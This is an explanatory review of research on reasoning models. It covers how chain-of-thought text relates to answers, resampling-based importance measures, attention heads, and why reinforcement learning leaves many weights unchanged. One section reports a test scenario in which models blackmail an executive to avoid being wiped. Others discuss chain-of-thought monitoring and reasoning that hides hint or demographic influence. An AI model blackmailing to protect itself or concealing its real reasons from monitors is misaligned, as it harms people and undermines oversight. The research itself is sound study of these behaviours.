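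Forced answering is a more direct check than a probe because the model itself produces the answer. It shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, which may differ from what it would conclude after more thought. An early answer is also not always available. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) forced answers from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. Accuracy was 1.5% from the question alone and 2% after the first step, then rose gradually. GSM8K problems are easy by current standards but need several steps of arithmetic, so whether an early answer is available may depend more on the number of steps than on difficulty.

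### The chain of thought as a record

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a reasoning chain comes after the answer has formed. They forced an answer after every sentence in chains from three models, including the RL-trained gpt-oss-20b and the distilled Qwen3-14B. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average near the middle of the chain. The jump came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b and after 13% to 23% in Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

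Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than task difficulty, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. But they excluded every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy recall questions on which R1 looked most performative.

They call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME chains. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. With 50% altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. The earlier text clearly affects the answer more, but altering half the numbers after the jump still changed more than a quarter of the answers, even though the chain before the jump was intact.

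Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the reasoning text of nine open models with logit-lens readings. At each step, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Training a model to imitate R1's reasoning had no consistent effect on agreement, which was 72% for both Qwen2.5-7B and its distilled counterpart, rose from 50% to 56% at 14 billion parameters, and fell from 66% to 56% at 32 billion. Because the test used the correct answer rather than the model's own, some of the disagreement may come from questions the model got wrong.

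Reasoning that leaves an answer unchanged can still serve as a check, which matters when the answer is wrong. *Reasoning Theater* describes a case in which R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3 but reasoned as if the question were about Python 2. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer reached 90%. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's prediction. Stopping at 90% confidence would have returned the answer that R1 later rejected.

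Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is riskiest on questions the model can answer from memory. The text may read as if the answer were still undecided when it was predictable from the first step, and a reader cannot tell from the text when or why the model chose it. When the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, as R1 seems to on GPQA-Diamond, the text is a better record, though probably still incomplete.

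Reinforcement learning may make the written steps more useful without changing what probes can read. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive training stages on addition problems. Probes could read the carried digits about equally well after supervised training and after the final stage, RLVR. But when each checkpoint was given chains of thought written by the others, all of them answered more accurately from those written after RLVR. Dalton also tried to change a carry by swapping activations between problems. Swapping whole activations never produced the expected answer in 64 test pairs. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap produced it in 1.6% of pairs for the supervised checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one, so neither method could reliably control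 the carries, even though probes could read them.

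## Measuring which reasoning steps change the answer

Researchers can test whether a sentence in the chain of thought affects a model's answer by letting the model continue many times with the sentence and many times without it, then comparing the final answers. This method can show which sentences led to the answer, whereas a probe can only show when the answer becomes predictable. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) used this method to look for "thought anchors", sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning.

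They ran the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one chain of thought that reached the right answer and one that didn't. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight kinds. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 15.5%, and expressions of doubt, which include backtracking, 14%.

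### From forced answers to counterfactual importance

The simplest measure is forced answering, as in the probe studies above. The researchers forced the model to answer 100 times after each sentence. A sentence scores highly if the answers just after it differ from those just before it. This measure underrates sentences that propose a calculation, because they don't yet contain a result the model can use in its answer.

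Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish. The researchers generated 100 rollouts that start just after a sentence S, and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence T in its place. They then compared the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Take an invented case with two possible answers. Without the sentence the rollouts split 80/20 between them, and with it they split 30/70. The divergence is

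0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.785 − 0.251 ≈ 0.53 nats

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the sentence had moved the split only from 80/20 to 75/25, the divergence would be 0.007 nats.

Often the model replaces a sentence with another that means the same thing, which hides the effect. Suppose that in 60 of the 100 rollouts without S, the model writes an equivalent sentence and the answers split 30/70 as before. In the other 40 it writes something different and they split 80/20. All 100 together split 50/50, and the divergence falls to 0.09. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the rollouts in which the replacement has a different meaning:

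importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

A is the final answer with the sentence, A′ is the final answer without it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". In the example, this keeps the 40 informative rollouts and gives 0.53 again.

The test for whether a replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original is crude. A small embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and a replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. That threshold is the median similarity between originals and replacements in the data, so about half of all replacements count as different whatever they mean. The filter can also leave very few rollouts. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01, which rises to about 0.05 with only ten usable replacements. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates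 based on fewer than ten replacements are unreliable.

The divergence also has no sign, so a sentence that makes a correct solution less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead uses a measure based on advantage, which reflects how much better or worse outcomes are with the original step than with resampled ones.

### A plan that decided the answer

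One of the ten problems was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so 5 × 4 = 20 is a tempting answer, but 6 is 0110 in binary and the number's leading zero doesn't count.

The model reached 20 in sentence 8. The share of rollouts that ended in the right answer then kept falling until sentence 12, which correctly raised the possibility of a leading zero, but this alone was not enough to correct the solution. The share rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal and using that to work out the digits. It then computed 419,430, noted that this lies between 2^18 and 2^19, and concluded in sentence 41 that the answer was 19.

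This plan largely determined the arithmetic that followed. Sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the chain, although it contains no calculation. Forced answering did not reveal its role at all. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in its place in other rollouts. Three led to wrong answers. The two that led to the right answer both proposed converting the number, and one explicitly said to convert it to decimal first, which is the same plan.

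The pattern held across the 20 chains. Calculations changed forced answers the most, but plans and expressions of doubt had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another distilled model, gave the same ranking on the same ten questions.

This affects how to read the forced-answer results from Scalena and colleagues, who found that a single sentence often settles the answer. In the RL-trained gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence within a chain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sentence that produces this jump may only complete a calculation whose result an earlier plan had made nearly inevitable. Their results also hint that the course of the reasoning is partly predictable. The wrong answers gpt-oss-20b considered along the way were mostly the same across separate rollouts on the same problem, with a median overlap of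 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a different causal score on mathematics problems and also reports that only a small subset of steps influences the answer. In its results, these steps are mixed in with "decorative" ones throughout the chain, so cutting the chain at a single point would leave many decorative steps in place.

A low score doesn't always mean that a step was unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a strong model reaches the right answer from any point in the chain. Every sentence then scores near zero, yet the model may still need to do the work somewhere in the text. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that the model often gets wrong. Their results therefore describe questions near the limit of the model's ability, and they used only ten questions.

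A high score also doesn't mean that a step was sound. The researchers measured how much a sentence raises or lowers the probability that a particular later sentence appears. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. It answered 89 instead of 90 because it counted 48 page numbers ending in 4 when there are 49. The sentence that first stated 89 raised the probability of the next one, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24. That doubt in turn raised the probability of several later checks by 0.25 to 0.32 each. One of them went back to the hundreds place, where the count was already correct, and none of them fixed the error.

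### Attention heads that single out sentences

Resampling treats the model as a black box. If some sentences steer the rest of the chain, later tokens probably attend to them, so Bogdan and colleagues looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, then computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. They call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

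Heads that scored highly on one half of the problems also tended to score highly on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The top 16 heads attended to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. Randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this similarity is common to heads in general.

To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers removed some of them and ran the model on 32 problems, 16 times each. The comparison heads came from the same layers.

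| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without comparison heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. At 512, the gap between the two kinds was significant (p = 0.02), but that is more than a quarter of the model's heads. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than their neighbours, a much weaker result than the finding that three heads controlled checking in the Countdown model.

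It is unclear whether reasoning training created the attention heads that focus on a few sentences. When the distilled and base versions of Qwen-14B read the same reasoning chains, the distilled model's most focused heads gave the top sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention as the base model's. The same comparison for R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no difference, and Bogdan and colleagues call the conclusion tenuous.

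Attention weights don't establish cause, so the researchers also blocked attention. They hid one sentence from all later tokens, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the base-16 problem, hiding sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its first answer, markedly affected sentence 43, where it compared the new answer of 19 with the old one. It also affected sentence 66, where the model suggested that leading zeros explained the difference. This gives a rough map of which steps depend on which, even when they are dozens of sentences apart.

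The three methods agree only weakly. The effects of blocking attention correlated with those of resampling at 0.20 on average, and with receiver-head scores at 0.19. Receiver-head scores correlated with the resampling effects at 0.22. A correlation of about 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, because resampling is noisy and also picks up indirect effects that pass through other sentences. There is some support for this explanation: the correlation between blocking and resampling rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart, where most effects are direct, and the overall correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 chains. Still, an attention score is a poor substitute for resampling when studying one particular sentence.

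Self-checks were among the sentences that receiver heads attended to most, yet their counterfactual importance was low. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection after a first answer leaves the answer unchanged. Later sentences may often refer back to a check that did not change the course of the reasoning.

Both attention methods have weaknesses. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so late in a chain they are spread over more sentences, which lowers the receiver-head scores of late sentences. Late sentences are also closer to the tokens that attend to them, which raises their scores, and the two effects may not cancel out. Blocking a sentence leaves a gap in the middle of the model's own text. The model saw no such gaps in training, so some of the measured effect may come from the unfamiliar input. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) nevertheless uses receiver-head scores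 to identify thought anchors in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, also a distilled model.

### From the chain of thought to the final answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, examined how three distilled models (R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the Qwen versions with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters) use the chain of thought when they write the final answer, which often includes a short explanation. In the middle layers they found "reasoning-focus heads", which attend strongly from the answer back to the chain. Such a head's attention moves forward through the chain as the model writes the answer, and often stops near a word like "wait", where the first solution ends and a check begins.

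To test causation, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They copied activations from one run into the other at the token where the chain states its conclusion, which moved the prediction up to about halfway towards the other answer. Replacing activations had the most effect at the chain's conclusion in earlier layers and at the last tokens of the answer in later layers. This shift occurred in roughly the same middle layers as the reasoning-focus heads. The model is evidently copying its stated conclusion into the answer. The experiment provides less evidence about the reasoning before that conclusion, since these questions hardly need any.

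Zhang and colleagues also propose using the heads to trace mistakes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r), which gives 6r² − 4r − 24, but it wrote that the constant term "C is 0". Around that point, a reasoning-focus head attended to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0, with about five times the average weight. The researchers infer that the model confused the zero cubic term with the constant. But the model had already left out the −24 when it wrote the combined expression as 0r³ + 6r² − 4r, so "C is 0" correctly described that expression. Resampling from each sentence would be a better way to find where the model dropped the −24.

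The only results for the full R1, which was trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, compare accuracy with and without a chain of thought. On MATH-500, the chain raised R1's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the distilled models' by about 10. R1 can do more of the reasoning without writing it down, so single sentences in its chains may well matter less on problems of this difficulty.

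### Removing an idea for good

Replacing one sentence often fails to remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a method that removes the idea again each time it returns. They delete a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the closest match to the deleted sentence. If the match is close enough, they cut the text at that point and let the model continue again. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

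They then defined a stricter importance measure, "counterfactual++", which uses only rollouts where the idea never returns:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The index j runs over every sentence from the replacement to the end, so a rollout does not count if the idea reappears at any later point.

The researchers applied these measures to a blackmail test that Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their chains of thought often contain lines like "My primary goal is survival", so a reader might conclude that a drive for self-preservation causes the blackmail.

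Macar and colleagues tested four larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B-A22B and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra were all trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. They call the fourth only "qwen-32b", so its training is unclear. For each model, they took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini classified the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

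Statements of self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. For an outcome that happens half the time, this is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, had clearly higher importance. The ordinary counterfactual measure had shown little difference between kinds of sentence. The researchers also inserted statements of self-preservation into the chains, which hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

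Plans score high partly because of how the score is defined. If the idea of threatening Kyle never returns in the text, the model can hardly go on to threaten him. The definition doesn't explain the low score for self-preservation, but the goal could still affect the behaviour even if the sentences expressing it are redundant. Removing a statement from sentence 20 onwards leaves any similar statements in sentences 1 to 19, and the prompt still tells the model to consider what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and note that a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes. The result is good evidence that these sentences have little effect by themselves, and that a monitor shouldn't treat them as the explanation for the behaviour.

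### Why handwritten edits mislead

An older way to test a chain of thought is to write a sentence into it and see whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write the sentence there itself. For an on-policy edit, they sample many continuations from the model and select one that expresses the desired meaning, such as doubt or concern about ethics.

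They compared off-policy and on-policy edits in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. Off-policy edits, which were handwritten or taken from other chains, mostly had effects near zero. On-policy edits had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. In one case the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a sentence about Kyle's passcode, and the model went on to quote an email about the passcode. In a 2026 presentation, Macar and colleagues explain that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites the inserted step.

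The table shows what happened immediately after an insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed plan | Mathematics: ignored / changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model's chain | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
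| Same model, different chain | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones, but it changed its immediate plan almost as often after off-policy sentences. The large difference in final outcomes must therefore arise mostly later in the chain, perhaps because the model returns to its original plan. In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than any other kind. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context than a remark about strategy does. These results are therefore strong evidence against using handwritten edits to study decisions like the one in the blackmail scenario, but only weak evidence against using them in mathematics.

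An on-policy sentence may also work better because it is more specific. When the model wrote that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, one on-policy edit was "However, that's speculative", which objects directly to that idea. A stock expression of doubt would fit anywhere and gives the model less to respond to. The researchers also had an AI agent write insertions while seeing the probability the model assigned to them. These worked less well than on-policy sentences too, so choosing probable words isn't enough to match the on-policy effect.

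Many studies of whether models use their reasoning rely on off-policy edits. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers late in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought and found that the answer rarely changed, but the model may have been disregarding numbers that didn't fit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) perturbs steps to argue that a chain of thought's causal role depends on task difficulty. It repeats part of its study on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which it describes as RL-trained, although DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to that model. In the repeat, the researchers altered the numbered steps that the model writes after its chain of thought has ended, so the result provides little evidence about the chain itself.

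### Small biases that add up

Sometimes the cause of an answer never appears in the chain of thought. A model that reads "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" may choose B without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues studied this in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the distilled model used in *Thought Anchors*. They selected 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint towards a wrong option made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose it. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

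They then pasted the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Thirty sentences that each add two percentage points would be enough to take an answer from 20% to 80%, and none of them would look suspicious to a reader. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so part of the bias comes from doubts it didn't raise.

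Macar and colleagues call this "nudged" reasoning. They argue that it differs from inventing a justification for an answer already chosen, since hints usually don't change the answer. Some of the rise is due to selection, because they used only chains that ended in the hinted answer, and pasting in almost all of a chain that favours B should produce B. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative. It would be useful to compare these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint, to see whether they build up differently.

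The same paper examines bias in hiring decisions made by Qwen3-8B, a distilled model. The model read a résumé for an IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The résumés differed only in the candidate's name and email address, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. The model almost never gave race or gender as a reason in its chains of thought.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Anchors*, 100 rollouts for each sentence in 20 chains of 144 sentences would come to about 288,000 rollouts, or some 600 million tokens if half of the chain remains to be written on average. To limit the compute for the résumés, the researchers generated 500 chains for each version, resampled only once from each sentence, and pooled the results for sentences with similar meanings. This gives a reliable average for a type of sentence but a less precise estimate for any one sentence.

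For one résumé, saying that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for white men tended to favour a yes, with a modest correlation of 0.25, which matches the direction of bias in earlier work. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of such sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The regression used no resampling, so that percentage is an association, and a sentence can predict a decision without influencing it. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its measured effect was tiny because the earlier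 reasoning had already determined the result.

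## How reinforcement learning changes a model's weights

A researcher who has a model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning can subtract one set from the other and see which numbers changed. Update sparsity is the share that stayed the same:

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights / total number of weights)

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of weights that training left unchanged, across ten models and seven training algorithms. These algorithms left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised training. Four of the seven, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), learn from responses already labelled as better or worse. The other three, including PPO and GRPO, reward the model's own attempts.

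In the largest pair, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model, 86.0% of the weights were the same. There was no supervised stage between the two models.

Nearly every weight matrix changed to a similar extent, except in the layer-normalisation components, which hardly changed. The changes also had nearly full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum in the four models checked. Rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe a matrix, and it differs from sparsity. A rank-one change can alter every entry of a matrix, while changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of its entries but has full rank. Rank counts every direction equally, however little it contributes, and tiny scattered changes almost always have full rank. The result therefore doesn't show that the gain in reasoning needs thousands of directions, and the rank-one adapters in the next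 section suggest that fewer are enough.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with a reward-based algorithm called PRIME, and froze every weight that had not changed the first time. Accuracy was slightly higher than before (72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500 for PRIME). More than 90% of the final weights matched those from the first run to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The match to within 0.0001 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because at the learning rate used, 0.0000005, a typical optimiser would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far. Many of the starting model's weights might also match to within 0.0001 before any of this training.

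Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. In two DPO runs that differed only in random seed, 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the data and algorithm differed too, the overlap was 59.1% of the weights changed in one run (23.0% expected by chance) and 33.2% of those changed in the other (12.9% expected by chance).

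Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model might have written itself. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model had almost no effect on sparsity. These results suggest that sparsity depends more on the source of the training text than on whether the method counts as reinforcement learning.

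### Updates too small for the number format

Developers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 values between one power of two and the next. Between 0.0625 and 0.125, neighbouring values are 0.0625 / 128 ≈ 0.00049 apart. A weight of 0.1 is stored as 0.100098, and the next value up is 0.100586. Rounding erases any update smaller than half a step, about 0.00024.

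If training raises this weight by 0.000001 at every step, its bfloat16 value changes only after about 240 steps. Most training systems also keep a "master" copy of the weights in the more precise float32 format, where the small updates add up. After 100 steps, the master copy holds about 0.100198 but the bfloat16 copy still holds 0.100098, so anyone comparing the bfloat16 weights would conclude that training did not change this weight.

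The threshold is proportional to the size of the weight. A weight of 0.001 needs only about four such steps.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes while training small Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models with GRPO. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weight values stayed the same from one step to the next.

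The usual optimiser, Adam, explains why the updates are so uniformly small. It moves each weight by

Δw = η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. If the gradient stays at g, then m is g and √v is the size of g, so the weight moves by η whether the gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is usually visible only in weights smaller than about 256 × 0.000003 = 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models were larger than that. Raising the learning rate would make more changes visible, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 0.000005.

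Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked at the same updates in four number formats while training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 with GRPO:

| Number format | Share of weights that changed per step |
|---|---|
| float32 (master copy) | 99.5% |
| float16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

This is the clearest evidence that sparsity depends on how the weights are stored. Two results from whole training runs are consistent with it. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, whose work the next part describes, raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which most of the sparsity disappeared when the weights were stored in float32.

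Rounding alone can't explain why a weight looks unchanged after a long run, though. If every step moved the weight of 0.1 by 0.000001 in the same direction, 10,000 steps would move it by 0.01, about 20 times the distance between stored values. If each step went up or down at random, the typical net movement would be only √10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, and the stored value would usually stay the same. So when a large weight looks unchanged after thousands of steps, its updates must have been unusually small or largely cancelled out. Mukherjee and colleagues saw some cancellation in their PRIME run, where about 8% of the weights changed during training and then returned to their starting values.

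The choice of optimiser also affects how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent changes far fewer weights than a standard version of Adam, with competitive performance. It suggests this is because Adam enlarges updates that would otherwise be rounded away. If two optimisers can train a model about equally well while changing very different numbers of weights, that number is a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

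Engineers have used this sparsity to send less data during training. In large training systems, one group of machines updates the weights and another uses them to generate new attempts, so the weights must be sent repeatedly from the first group to the second. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed bfloat16 values of a 7-billion-parameter model, which reduced each transfer from 14 GB to about 108 MB and gave the receiving machines exactly the same weights as a full transfer. Hu and colleagues cut the transfer time for a 106-billion-parameter model on a slow network from 45.6 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

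These transfers reproduce the full bfloat16 model exactly, but that model already lacks most of the latest updates. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) argues that this harms learning, because the model that generates the attempts is not quite the one being trained. It proposes rounding up or down at random. In the example above, after 100 steps the master weight is about a fifth of the way from 0.100098 to 0.100586, so the system would send the higher value about a fifth of the time, and the values sent would average out to the master weight. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies training that updates bfloat16 weights directly and finds that it needs a larger learning rate to make up for the lost updates.

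### Corrected figures

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance can miss real changes in small weights. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, even though bfloat16 can represent more than 100 values between the two. In their appendix, a tolerance a thousand times stricter lowered the unchanged share from 80.8% to 52.5% for a model trained with PPO, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with GRPO.

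In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that scales with the size of the weight and is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised training. The table gives some of their pairs.

| Before training | After training | Method | Weights unchanged |
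|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | GRPO, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |
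| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both models started from the same base and reached similar scores in mathematics. The difference between the two kinds of training remains after the correction. However, developers typically use smaller learning rates for reinforcement learning, which alone would hide more of its updates.

The new test can give a much lower figure for unchanged weights. Using the old tolerance, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparsity Curse* that 77.4% of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's weights were unchanged, compared with 53.8% under the new test. The 86.0% figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero also comes from the old tolerance, so it may be too high. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues give a figure for that model under a stricter test.

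Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the changed weights overlapped among five models that different developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each pair, they divided the number of weights changed in both models by the number changed in either. In one layer, this ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

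The chance figure is high because each run changed so many weights. If two runs each change 60% of the weights at random, 36% of the weights change in both runs and 84% change in at least one, which gives 0.36 / 0.84 = 0.43. An observed value of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. The runs do tend to change the same weights, but the overlap is far too small for every run to be changing the same fixed subnetwork.

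Some of the overlap may come from rounding. An update is more likely to survive rounding when the weight is small, so two runs would tend to change the same small weights even if training updated all weights equally. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size. But size may not explain all of the overlap, because Zhu and colleagues found that the changes form stripes along particular rows or columns of the matrices, which appear early in training and stay in place.

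### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain these patterns with three successive constraints, which they call gates.

The first gate limits the size of each step. Because reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, one step changes the output probabilities only slightly. Supervised training can pull the model towards text it would rarely have written. If a step changes the probabilities by at most K, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, then for small steps the change in the weights is limited to about

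‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K / μ)

Here μ is the smallest curvature along the directions in which the weights move, where curvature measures how strongly a change in the weights affects the output. If some of the changes barely affect the output, μ is close to zero and the bound is loose. The clipping in GRPO-style algorithms also limits K, which may be why removing the explicit drift penalty had so little effect on sparsity.

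The second gate concerns where the step goes. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, and it stretches some directions much more than others. For example, a matrix might multiply the first number of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.1. The first direction is its principal direction, since most of the matrix's effect lies along it. Zhu and colleagues argue that the principal directions in a pretrained model carry much of what it has learned, and that disturbing them changes its behaviour sharply. A step that must keep the output nearly the same therefore tends to avoid these directions and go "off the principals".

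A standard theorem limits how far a small update can rotate the principal directions:

sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / gap

The gap is the difference between the amounts of stretching, which is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 in the example. An update of size 0.01 can therefore turn the principal direction by at most 0.2 degrees.

The third gate is bfloat16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes. Training therefore tends to change some regions of the network more than others, and the rounding makes this difference look like a sharp division between changed and unchanged weights.

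The paper's theorems show that a small update can't disturb the principal directions much, wherever it lands. This is weaker than the subtitle's claim that reinforcement learning "provably" learns off the principals, because showing that training avoids those directions requires experiments.

### Testing the account

Zhu and colleagues compared weights before and after each kind of training for Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions and left the amounts of stretching almost the same, while supervised training changed both much more. This fits the account, but the result would be the same if reinforcement learning just made smaller updates.

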